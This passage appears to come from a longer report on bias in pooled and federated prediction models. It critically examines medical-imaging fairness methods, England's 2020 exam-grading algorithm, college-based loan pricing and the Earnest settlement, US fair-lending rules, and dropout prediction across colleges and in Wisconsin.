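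Each site first reduces bias in its own training with any method, such as reweighting, and starts with the usual weight. In each round it tests the shared model on its own records to get its local gap, $F_k$. The server must also compute the overall gap, $F$, without seeing any single site's figures. Suppose the network has 100 ill Black patients, and the model correctly identifies 15 of them at one hospital. That hospital contributes 15/100 to the network's sensitivity for Black patients, and an encryption protocol reveals only the sum over all hospitals to the server. The hospitals do the same for White patients, and $F$ is the difference between the two sums.

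Each site then works out its distance from the overall gap, $\Delta_k = |F - F_k|$. If it has no positive cases from one of the groups, $F_k$ doesn't exist, and the site uses the distance between its accuracy and the network's instead. The new weight is

$$\omega_k^{\text{new}} = \omega_k^{\text{old}} + \beta\,(\bar{\Delta} - \Delta_k)$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average distance across all the sites and $\beta$ sets how strongly fairness affects the weights. With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary federated averaging. The server rescales the weights to add up to 1 and averages the sites' parameters with them.

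The three hospitals from the first section have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the overall gap is −0.10 and the local gaps are −0.12, −0.07 and 0, the distances from the overall gap are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, with an average of 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the new weights are 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05.

The smallest hospital, the only one where the model treats both groups equally, has lost half its influence. If the gaps stayed the same, its weight would reach zero in the next round. The rule gives more weight to sites that resemble the overall network, whether or not they are fair, and relies on each site's own corrections to reduce the gap. Hospitals with unusual patients, often the ones pooling was meant to help, are the most likely to lose influence.

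FairFed did well in simulations with very uneven sites. Ezzeldin and colleagues split the older census income records so that the ratio of men to women varied sharply between sites. The gap by sex was −0.174 with federated averaging, 0.052 with the best purely local correction and −0.017 with FairFed plus reweighting, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. When the sites had similar ratios of men to women, FairFed was no better than the local corrections (0.013 against 0.014). For every method they reported the settings that gave the smallest gap, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

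The gain was much smaller when the data were divided by real geography. With 1.66 million census records from the 50 states and Puerto Rico, the gap between non-White and White people in identifying high earners was −0.062 with federated averaging, −0.066 when each state also reweighted its own data, and −0.050 with FairFed. FairFed left four fifths of the federated averaging gap, with almost no loss of accuracy. The study included no local or centralised models, so it can't show how joint training itself affected the gap.

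Chang and Shokri found a racial gap of 0.514 for the same income threshold, about eight times as large. They compared nine groups instead of two, counted false positives as well as missed high earners, and worked state by state. They also found that local reweighting by race helped, while Ezzeldin and colleagues found that it had no effect. The uneven distribution of racial groups across states could explain some of this. White people make up 26% of Hawaii's records and 96% of Vermont's, so a state can correct the gap within its own records without changing the differences between states.

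### Eye scans, X-rays and skin images

Medical images differ more between sites than census forms do. Chang and Shokri repeated their comparison on skin images from four medical centres, with 1,500 training images from each. At all four centres, the federated model was 6 to 18 percentage points less accurate than the local one, and its accuracy gap between the sexes was more than twice as wide. A centralised model was slightly more accurate than the local ones, and its gap was clearly wider at only one centre. But the federated model's accuracy also varied by about 11 points between runs, so its training had probably just failed to converge, and a hospital would reject such a model for its accuracy alone.

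The *FairFedMed* benchmark of Li and colleagues has two parts. The first covers 16,681 patients of a Boston eye hospital, 49% of them with glaucoma, divided into three artificial sites with slightly different mixes of race, sex, language and ethnicity. The second has 10,000 chest X-rays from each of CheXpert and MIMIC, so its two sites are real hospitals. Li and colleagues chose the X-rays so that 40.5% from each hospital showed disease. This makes comparisons between groups cleaner, but it also removes the difference in disease rates that lets a network predict disease by recognizing the hospital, so the benchmark is easier than a real federation.

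Standard federated averaging left wide gaps between racial groups on the 2D retinal images. Although White patients make up 77% of the data, their AUC at one site was the lowest at 0.719, compared with 0.786 for Black patients and 0.815 for Asian patients.

Li and colleagues' own method, FairLoRA, starts from CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, and leaves its parameters frozen. It adds a small correction to them:

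$$\Delta W = U\, S_g\, V$$

All groups share the matrices $U$ and $V$, but each group $g$ has its own short list of scaling numbers, $S_g$. An image from a Black patient therefore updates $U$, $V$ and the scaling numbers for Black patients, but not those for other groups. The server averages each piece across sites, so a hospital with few Black patients still benefits from training on Black patients' images at other hospitals.

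The table compares FairLoRA with PromptFL, which also uses CLIP but trains only the text prompt that goes into it. The figures are AUCs.

| Images and site | PromptFL, Black | PromptFL, White | FairLoRA, Black | FairLoRA, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D retinal images, site 2 | 0.701 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.812 |
| 2D retinal images, site 3 | 0.732 | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.788 |
| 3D eye scans, site 2 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.822 |
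| 3D eye scans, site 3 | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 0.832 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC | 0.709 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 0.856 |

On the chest X-rays, FairLoRA cut the gap between Black and White patients from 0.108 to 0.033, almost entirely by improving results for Black patients. On the 3D scans, results improved for both groups and the gap narrowed slightly. On the 2D retinal images, the gap grew from 0.030 to 0.085 at one site and from 0.018 to 0.078 at the other, where results for Black patients got worse.

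Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that FairLoRA significantly improves fairness across groups. They rely mainly on a score that divides the overall AUC by one plus the sum of the absolute differences between it and each group's AUC. A higher overall AUC can raise this score even if the groups drift apart. At site 2, the score rose from 0.680 to 0.730 on the 2D images while the gap between Black and White patients nearly tripled. The equalised-odds style measures, which Li and colleagues consider less reliable with more than two groups, got worse there.

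FairLoRA also requires each patient's race, or whichever attribute it is correcting for, and handles only one attribute at a time. When Li and colleagues withheld race at diagnosis and used the population's average racial mix instead, the AUC on the 3D scans fell only from 0.833 to 0.828.

Only one of their experiments tests joint training. They trained FairLoRA separately at each of the three eye-hospital sites and compared the results with the federated version. Federation raised the overall AUC and the AUCs of the racial groups by one to three points on average. But if all groups gain about the same amount, the gaps between them hardly change. The patients at all three sites also came from one hospital and were photographed on the same make of equipment. They report no such comparison for the two real hospitals, where the answer would matter more.

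## School attended as a stand-in for race and class in exam grades and loans

Designers of exam-grading and lending models supply the institution directly, as a school's past results or a college's loan default rate, because it helps predict the outcome, whereas a model trained on X-rays or cancer slides has to infer the hospital from traces in the image. England's exam regulator had data from schools across the country, and American student lenders could look up each college's default rate. In both cases, two people with similar records could be treated differently because of where they had studied.

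### How England's exam model set grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19, including A-levels, which most university applicants in England take at 18. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and to rank the pupils in that subject.

Ofqual (2020), in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, reports that the teachers' grades would have raised the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Some schools were also likely to be more generous than others, so a pupil's grade would have depended on their school's approach. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but used a statistical model to decide how many pupils at each school would get each grade.

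The model started from the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted for whether this year's pupils had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The predicted share of pupils at grade $k$ or above was

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

Here $c_k$ is the school's past share at that grade or above. The terms $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the shares that a national table predicts for this year's pupils and for the earlier ones, based on the A-level grades that pupils with given GCSE results usually achieve. The factor $r$ is the proportion of pupils with GCSE records in this year's group or the earlier one, whichever is lower.

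In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils had achieved a B or above. The national table predicted 38.3% for those pupils and 43.7% for this year's, a difference of 5.4 points. With $r$ = 0.89, the new prediction was 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4 = 47.5%. The school had 35 pupils, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking got at least a B. The pupil ranked last got a U, a fail, whatever grade the teachers had proposed. Ofqual then moved the grade boundaries slightly to match national predictions, which could change the provisional grades of pupils close to a boundary.

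National data therefore served mainly to correct for changes in the school's intake. If this year's pupils resembled earlier ones, $q_k$ and $p_k$ cancelled and the school's past results determined the grades. A pupil's GCSE results affected their grade only through the school's total.

Suppose a school has had no A* grades, the highest available, in three years. One of its 20 pupils this year was in the top decile nationally at GCSE, where past intakes had a pupil in the fifth decile instead. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of pupils in the top decile get an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. The stronger pupil therefore raises the school's predicted share of A* grades by 1.8 percentage points, or about a third of a pupil. That is too little for an A*, so the pupil gets an A at best unless the final national adjustment raises their grade.

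A rule like this carries forward differences between richer and poorer pupils, because they attend different schools. In 2019, 43.9% of A-level grades at private schools were A or above, compared with 19.8% at comprehensives (state schools that do not select pupils by ability).

Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 subjects, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of pupils. The test left out schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject and assumed that the teachers' rankings were correct. An error of one grade can decide whether a university accepts an applicant.

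### Why small classes escaped the model

The past results of a handful of pupils are weak evidence about the next handful. Ofqual therefore measured the size of each school's entry in a subject by combining the number of pupils this year, $n_{\text{now}}$, with the total over the past years, $n_{\text{past}}$:

$$N = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{now}}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}$$

If $N$ was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the model to set how many pupils got each grade. In between, it combined the two on a sliding scale. For a school with equal classes every year and three years of past results, $N$ is one and a half times the class size. Classes of up to three pupils kept their teachers' grades, and classes of ten or more got the model's. For a class of six, the teachers' grades had 60% of the weight.

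Because the teachers' grades were generous, this exemption raised results most in the subjects that schools teach in small groups.

| Subject | Schools using teachers' grades alone | Schools using the model alone | Grades at A or above, compared with the national prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72.4% | 2.6% | +19.7 points |
| Music | 68.9% | 3.2% | +17.5 points |
| German | 69.7% | 2.1% | +15.8 points |
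| Sociology | 10.6% | 64.8% | +0.6 points |
| Psychology | 8.3% | 71.2% | +0.5 points |
| Mathematics | 9.1% | 70.9% | +0.4 points |

Ofqual had expected this. In a simulation in which teachers gave 30% of pupils one grade too many, the exemption raised the overall share of grades at A or above by about 0.9 percentage points. Ofqual considered lowering everyone else's grades to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to pupils in larger classes.

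### Who gained and who lost

Across all A-level entries, the model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades (35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more), raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. The share of grades at A or above still rose from 2019 at every type of school, but by very different amounts.

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
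| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, independent of the local council) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Small classes are the likely reason that the share of top grades changed by different amounts at different types of school in 2020. Private schools more often teach small groups and subjects such as Latin, while the colleges tend to teach large groups. Ofqual did not make this link and attributed the spread to differences seen in a typical year. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, given Ofqual's own figures. Between 2018 and 2019 the share of top grades fell by between 1.1 and 1.9 points at all five types of school, a spread of 0.8 points, compared with 4.4 points in 2020.

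The advantage of private schools looks smaller when gains are measured relative to starting levels. The share of top grades rose by about 11% at private schools and 10% at comprehensives. Colleges were the most clearly disadvantaged, with a rise of about 1.5%.

Ofqual also checked the grades for bias by sex, ethnicity, eligibility for free school meals and other characteristics, and found no evidence that the process had introduced any. It compared the gaps between groups in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019. This could reveal a new gap, but a model that repeats each school's past results will tend to pass, because it is being compared with the past gaps. The check also could not show whether an able pupil at a school with weak results had received too low a grade.

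The authorities abandoned the model on 17 August 2020, within days of pupils receiving their results, and decided to award the teachers' grades, according to the official guidance page *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). Pupils kept the model's grade if it was higher, according to Ofqual's later *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), so at least 37.7% of A-level grades must have ended up at A or above.

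The reversal removed the school's record from most pupils' grades, but grades then depended on how generous each school had been, which was the problem the model was meant to solve. Ofqual cites research suggesting that teachers may also underestimate high-achieving pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds.

### The price of a loan by college

Some US lenders use an applicant's college to decide whether to offer a loan and at what price. Upstart, an online lender, uses machine learning on data that includes the applicant's degree level, college and area of study, according to Welbeck and Kaufman (2020) of the Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit group.

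The Student Borrower Protection Center tested Upstart by applying for dozens of loans in the name of one fictional person, changing only his college. He was a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year (KPBS, 2020). The centre's report, *Educational Redlining* (2020), found that he would pay nearly $3,499 more over five years, or about $58 a month, as a graduate of Howard University than as a graduate of New York University (NYU). The loan was for $30,000, according to BMCC's *Borrowing costs depend on college status, study finds*. About 90% of Howard's students are Black, compared with 6% of NYU's, according to a letter that the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, sent to Upstart (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2020).

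The report also found that Wells Fargo, a large bank, would charge a hypothetical community college student $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan than a similar student at a four-year college. The college a borrower attends is therefore a proxy for class as well as race.

The Upstart test is good evidence that the college changed the price, because everything else about the applicant stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about race, because a White graduate of Howard would presumably have received the same offer as a Black one, and Howard and NYU differ in many ways besides race. The test also can't show whether Howard graduates with the applicant's job and income default more often, which a lender would need to show to justify the price.

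Even so, a price that depends only on the college can produce a large racial gap. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from Howard and NYU, and each group has the same racial mix as its college. About 94% of the lender's Black applicants would come from Howard, compared with about 10% of its other applicants. By the same arithmetic as for hospitals A and B, Black applicants would pay about $2,900 more on average (0.84 × $3,499). Few pairs of colleges differ as much in racial mix as these two, so the gap across a lender's whole business would be much smaller.

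Upstart and Wells Fargo disputed the findings, according to Fintech Nexus. A review published by Senator Warren's office supported the centre's concern. It argued that Upstart's use of a college's average admission test score could lead to discrimination, because minority students disproportionately attend colleges with lower averages.

In December 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), the Student Borrower Protection Center and Upstart agreed to examine the lender's results together. The LDF's *LDF and Student Borrower Protection Center Announce Fair Lending Testing Agreement* (2020) explains that the agreement covered Upstart's fair lending outcomes and the best ways to use and test unconventional data in credit models. With data on a lender's real applicants, reviewers can make comparisons that fictional applicants don't allow. They can compare approval rates and prices by race, check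 whether predicted defaults match actual ones in each group, and retrain the model without the applicant's college to see how much accuracy it loses.

### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts went further and made a lender stop using college averages. On 10 July 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Disparate Impact Lives*). The terms are in the attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

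Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the cohort default rate, which is the average rate at which a college's borrowers default. The US Department of Education publishes this rate for each college. Applicants with higher total scores got better interest rates. The attorney general alleged that including the default rate made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied the allegations and any breach of the law.

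Earnest's staff, rather than a machine learning algorithm, chose this proxy and the model's other variables, and set their weights, according to what they thought would predict default. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce the earlier model's decisions. A model built this way can learn a penalty from its labels even if its designers drop the variable that caused it. The attorney general alleged that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects.

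Applicants could not easily find out that their college had counted against them. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan, but staff at Earnest had to choose the reasons from a menu that sometimes omitted some of the educational variables. When the right reason was missing, they chose another.

The settlement bars Earnest from using the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. It also requires yearly fair lending tests and an inventory of the data behind every model.

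### Federal law on unequal effects

The case against Earnest relied on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be illegal if it harms one group more than another without a legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The federal government has now abandoned this principle for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change.

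On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the effects test and stated that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and set 21 July 2026 as the effective date (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

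Opponents have challenged the rule in two federal courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

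Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In the Earnest case, the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that using the default rate broke the federal act and therefore the state's consumer protection law. The CFPB's new reading would weaken that claim. But the office also alleged that the practice was unfair under the state law in its own right, a claim that states might still be able to bring.

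### Why more data can strengthen the proxy

Adding records can make a model rely more on the institution. Suppose a lender knows nothing about a group of applicants except their colleges, and wants to predict how many will default. If it has few past borrowers from a college, their default rate could be high or low by chance, so a careful model keeps its prediction close to the average for all colleges. As borrowers accumulate, it trusts the college's own rate more. The standard formula for the weight on the college's own rate is

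$$\text{weight} = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of past borrowers from the college, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual outcomes and $\tau^2$ is the variance of true default rates between colleges.

Suppose 10% of all borrowers default and the colleges' true default rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, $\tau^2$ is 0.0016, and their ratio is about 56. If a college's observed and true default rates are both 6 points above average, the model's penalty depends on how many past borrowers the college has. With 10 borrowers, the weight is 0.15, and the model adds 0.9 points to the predicted risk of each applicant from that college. With 1,000 borrowers, the weight is 0.95 and the model adds 5.7 points, so the same applicants get a penalty about six times as large. A lender that uses the cohort default rate doesn't have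 to collect the records, because the government has already calculated the average.

Ofqual considered a rule with the same form for mixing its model's predictions with the teachers' grades. It would have given the model a weight of $N/(N+6)$, which is 71% when $N$ is 15. Ofqual rejected it because teachers' grades would still have had a noticeable influence in large classes. Under the rule it adopted, the model's weight reached 100% when $N$ was 15.

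More information about each person reduces the college's influence. If a lender also knows each applicant's income, debts and occupation, these may explain much of the difference between colleges, which reduces $\tau^2$ and leaves less for the college to predict. Pooling more records of the same kind increases the college's influence, because it removes the uncertainty that had kept that influence small. Chen and colleagues described this as the difference between noise and variance.

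### Removing the institution from a model

The simplest remedy is to drop the feature, as Earnest must. Other features may still reveal the college, such as the town where the applicant lived at 20 or an unusual degree. Designers of models that predict student dropout must also decide whether to drop school-level features.

The accuracy lost by dropping the school depends on how much of the same information the other features contain. In the example above, differences between colleges account for under 2% of the variance in who defaults (0.0016 divided by 0.09). Ranking applicants by college alone would still give an AUC of about 0.62, so the college has some predictive value, though it is a weak predictor. The Earnest settlement does not report what the company lost by dropping it. In England, nobody could measure the accuracy lost by dropping the school's record, because pupils did not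 sit the exams that summer.

A lender can also coarsen the feature by putting colleges into groups, so that the model sees only the group. The result depends on which colleges it groups together. Suppose four colleges have equal numbers of borrowers:

| College | Default rate | Share of borrowers who are Black |
|---|---|---|
| W | 14% | 80% |
| X | 12% | 20% |
| Y | 10% | 60% |
| Z | 8% | 10% |

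Suppose also that W and Y have low average admission test scores, while X and Z have high ones. The next table shows how much information about risk each version of the feature keeps, measured as a share of the variance in default rates between colleges. It also shows how much higher the average predicted risk is for Black borrowers than for others.

| What the model sees | Information about risk kept | Racial gap in predicted risk |
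|---|---|---|
| Each college | 100% | 1.7 points |
| Two groups by default rate (W and X, Y and Z) | 80% | 0.6 points |
| Two groups by test score (W and Y, X and Z) | 20% | 1.1 points |
| No college information | 0% | 0 points |

Grouping colleges by average test score loses most of the information about risk but keeps about two thirds of the racial gap. Grouping them by default rate does roughly the reverse. The numbers are invented to make the contrast clear, and if default rates followed race closely across colleges, no grouping would separate risk from race. But the example shows why replacing a college's name with a less detailed feature, such as its average test score, is not necessarily fairer.

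Ofqual also considered coarsening for schools with no past results in a subject, using either the national distribution of grades or the results of similar schools. It rejected this because it would then have treated these schools very differently from a school that had entered a single pupil in the past, and it used the teachers' grades instead.

The broadest remedy is to search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. A lender trains many versions of its model, with different features, groupings and weights, then compares their accuracy and their gaps on the same applicants. Some versions might leave out the applicant's college or replace it with a broader category. The lender can then see how much accuracy each change would lose before choosing. To measure the gaps, it must know or estimate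 its applicants' race, and the new CFPB rule gives it less legal reason to try.

Chang and Shokri's census experiments give the closest measurement of how much accuracy is lost by correcting bias. Reweighting removed most of the gap between the sexes with little loss. This is encouraging, but the experiments simulated income prediction, not lending, and corrected for a recorded attribute rather than a proxy such as the school attended.

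## Dropout prediction across colleges and across a state

Colleges and schools also use prediction models on their own students, usually to decide whom to help. Like small hospitals with mostly poor patients, small colleges with many poor students ought to gain most from pooling. US privacy law makes it hard for colleges to exchange student records, so most of the research has tested whether they can share trained models instead.

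### Four universities that shared models but no records

Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, predicted whether first-year students at four public US universities would return to the same university the following autumn. The universities together enrol more than 200,000 students a year, and the share of first-year students who returned ranged from 56% at one to 98% at another. Each university trained a model on students who had entered before autumn 2019 and shared only the finished model. Gardner and colleagues then tested the models on students who entered in autumn 2019.

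They compared the local model with three ways of using other universities' models. A university could use one other university's model unchanged. It could average the predictions of the other three universities' models. For example, if those models predicted a 90%, 84% and 78% chance that a student would return, the average would be 84%. Or it could feed the other models' predictions into its own model as extra inputs.

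No model learned from more than one university's records, so none of this is pooling. Averaging three models can cancel some of their individual errors, but it can't learn a pattern too rare to show up in any one university's data. Gardner and colleagues also ruled out federated learning because it requires institutions to train together.

Using a model from a single other university was risky. At university C, university A's model had an AUC 0.094 lower than the local model's. The average of the three outside models was safer, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that it performed about as well as a local model at every university. They measured fairness with the AUC gap, the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among four groups defined by sex and under-represented minority status. The figures are for logistic regression, which performed best.

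| University | Training records | Students who return | AUC of the average compared with the local model | AUC gap, local model | AUC gap, average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 80% | −0.022 | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| B | 1,000 | 56% | +0.025 | 0.311 | 0.255 |
| C | 20,000 | 94% | −0.050 | 0.121 | 0.083 |
| D | 30,000 | 98% | +0.003 | 0.321 | 0.364 |

None of the differences in overall AUC is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models are equally good. At university C, the data are compatible with a loss of about 0.11. One would expect help from other institutions to matter most at university B, which has only 1,000 training records. Its estimated gain is 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.15.

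The AUC gap narrowed slightly at three universities and widened at the fourth, but all the changes are small compared with the uncertainty. If university B's entering classes were of similar size, its test set had only about 80 students, perhaps eight of them men from under-represented minorities. University D had many more students, but only 2% of them left, so each group's AUC depends on a handful of leavers. The study therefore has too little data to show whether sharing models changes the gap by a moderate amount.

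Gardner and colleagues tested 24 combinations of university and model, including the local models, and found a gap significantly different from zero in 20 of them. That count slightly overstates the evidence, because their test would find a significant gap by chance about 20% of the time even if the model worked equally well for all four groups. With a stricter cut-off that allows for this, about 15 of the 24 gaps remain significant, including all 12 at universities A and D.

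Those gaps persisted whichever university's model Gardner and colleagues used. At university D, the gap was at least 0.32 with every model. A likely reason is that the available features, such as grades, test scores and course load, explain departures better for some groups than for others. Chen and colleagues would class this as noise, which more records of the same kind can't remove. But at each university, all six models were tested on the same students, so an unusual handful of leavers could also have produced a gap in all six.

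In 17 of the 24 combinations, the group with the lowest AUC was women who did not belong to an under-represented minority. More records from under-represented students would not obviously help these women.

### Which colleges can borrow a model

Except for University B, these were large universities with ample data. In *Towards Fair and Privacy-Aware Transfer Learning for Educational Predictive Modeling*, Yao, Cortez and Yu (2025) studied community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and enrol many students from poor families. They used records of more than 800,000 students at 23 community colleges in one southeastern state and four research universities in three states. For each community college, they compared neural networks trained on other institutions' students with a local model.

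Some borrowed models did much worse than the local ones. To find out when, Yao and colleagues compared each pair of institutions on 64 public statistics, such as size, the courses students take, student demographics, completion rates, cost and financial aid. Similarity on these measures accounted for 60% of the variation in how much accuracy a borrowed model lost (R² = 0.600), but under 6% of the variation in the AUC gap (R² = 0.056).

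The 60% may mostly reflect the difference between research universities and community colleges. The similarity scores fell into two clusters, 0.15 to 0.45 and 0.65 to 0.95, and the lower one probably consists of research universities paired with community colleges. If so, the result mainly shows that a research university's model works badly at a community college, and gives less guidance on choosing between two community colleges. The most similar institution's model still beat the average borrowed model at 21 of the 23 colleges, but it generally did worse than a local model and did not noticeably improve fairness.

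The 6% has two possible explanations. Fairness may depend on things that public statistics don't capture, as the intensive-care results suggested. Or the AUC gap may be too noisy at small colleges to predict. A college's gap depends on its smallest group, and if most of the variation between measured gaps is chance, even a perfect measure of similarity would have a low R-squared.

Luzan and Brooks (2024), in *Evaluation of the Instance Weighting Strategy for Transfer Learning*, adjusted one institution's model to match the distribution of students at the institution that would use it. The adjusted model fitted better overall and for every demographic group. It also reduced the disparity between groups in a simulated programme that could reach only 10% of students. Yao and colleagues point out that this method needs access to records from both institutions, and privacy rules often prevent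 that access.

### Continuing training at a demographically different college

Yao and colleagues also tested directly whether more diverse data makes a model fairer. They used sequential training, in which one institution trains a model and passes it to another, which trains it further on its own students without either sharing records. Because the further training can overwrite what the model learned at the first institution, they used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most there.

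For each community college, they began with the model of the most similar institution. Then, among institutions with an overall similarity above 0.6, they continued training at the one whose students differed most demographically. If the lower cluster does consist of research universities, the 0.6 cutoff excluded them, and the added diversity came from other community colleges in the same state.

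The AUC stayed about the same overall. The original model had an AUC gap above 0.10 at 11 of the 23 colleges, and the gap fell at eight of them after the extra training. Yao and colleagues conclude that sequential training can improve fairness without harming performance, particularly for models that start out unfair.

Some of the fall is almost certainly regression to the mean, the effect that exaggerated the gains of weak blood-donation centres. Choosing colleges with large measured gaps tends to select those where chance inflated the gap. If a college's true gap is 0.09 and a few unusual students push the measured gap to 0.14, the college counts as one of the unfair cases, but a second model with the same true gap will probably have a smaller measured gap.

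We can estimate how often the gap would fall if the extra training did nothing on average. Suppose that measured gaps follow a bell curve and that the selected colleges are those above its middle, which is nearly the case for 11 of 23. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a college's gap under one model and its gap under the other, the chance that the second gap is smaller is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

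If the two gaps are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), this is 75%, or about eight of 11 colleges. If the correlation is 0.5, it is 67%, or about seven. Some correlation is likely because both models were tested on the same students. Eight of 11 is therefore about what we would expect if the extra training didn't help. Even if each college had only a 50% chance of a favorable result, at least eight of 11 would have one 11% of the time.

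Yao and colleagues also report that the distribution of gaps changed more among colleges with larger initial gaps. They take this as a sign that the method helps most where it is most needed, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

The comparison across all the colleges avoids this selection problem. The two distributions of gaps still differed there by more than 5% of the range of the data, the cut-off for a notable difference. This is some evidence of a real change, but not strong evidence, because two random samples of 23 from the same distribution would often differ by more than that.

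The experiment also has no control that would isolate the effect of diversity, because the sequentially trained model was trained on more students than the original as well as more varied ones. Yao and colleagues could have continued training at a demographically similar college with the same number of students, and measured the gaps again on a later year's entrants. They also did not train a model on the combined records, so we can't tell from the study how sequential training compares with pooling.

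### A different cut-off for each group

A college that buys a finished model can't retrain it on more diverse data, but it can choose the cut-off for flagging a student. Yao and colleagues compared the default cut-off with one based on the college's overall past retention and with separate cut-offs based on each group's past retention. Both custom methods identified more of the students who later left, with no notable change in a combined measure of correct and incorrect predictions. Only the group-specific cut-offs narrowed the differences in error rates between men and women and between under-represented minorities and other students.

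By contrast, three established methods for adapting a model to a new institution without labelled data did not help, and many of the adapted models did worse than the unadapted borrowed model. The simplest intervention worked best, but it needs past retention figures for each group, so a brand-new college could not use it.

The difficulty with separate cut-offs is that two students with the same predicted risk can be treated differently because of their race or sex. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, interviewed civil-rights lawyers about a Wisconsin system that used race to predict dropout. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, explained that a government body's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout could be such an interest, but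 not if the system fails to prevent it. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union saw a potential violation where a label stigmatises students without benefiting them. Public colleges that set separate cut-offs by race would face the same test, and would arguably find it harder to pass, because the cut-off makes race decisive for some students.

Separate cut-offs may be justified because the same score may not mean the same risk for every group. Suppose a borrowed model overstates minority students' chances of returning by ten points and is right about everyone else, and the college offers help to anyone with a predicted chance below 60%. A minority student with a true chance of 55% gets a score of 65% and no help, while another student with the same true chance gets help. A cut-off of 70% for minority students would treat the two alike. This argument holds only if the model's errors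 differ by group, which a college must check against its own students' outcomes.

### Wisconsin's statewide model

From 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System pooled school records from the whole state to predict which pupils in the middle grades would graduate from high school on time. According to *Of Needles and Haystacks*, a paper on how the state built the system, it covered more than 225,000 students. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, explain that the state's education department trained new models every year for each grade, using the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. The models had more than 40 inputs, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, race, sex and family income. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System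 (DEWS) Dashboards* also list the school attended as an input.

Few districts could have built a model alone. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students per grade and more than 400 districts, or about 160 per grade in an average district. About 10% of students don't graduate on time, so data on five cohorts from such a district would include about 80 students who didn't.

The system labelled a student high risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of error, was below 78.5%. About 11% of students got this label each year. *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), by The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reports that when the system predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White ones. The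 Markup also found that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

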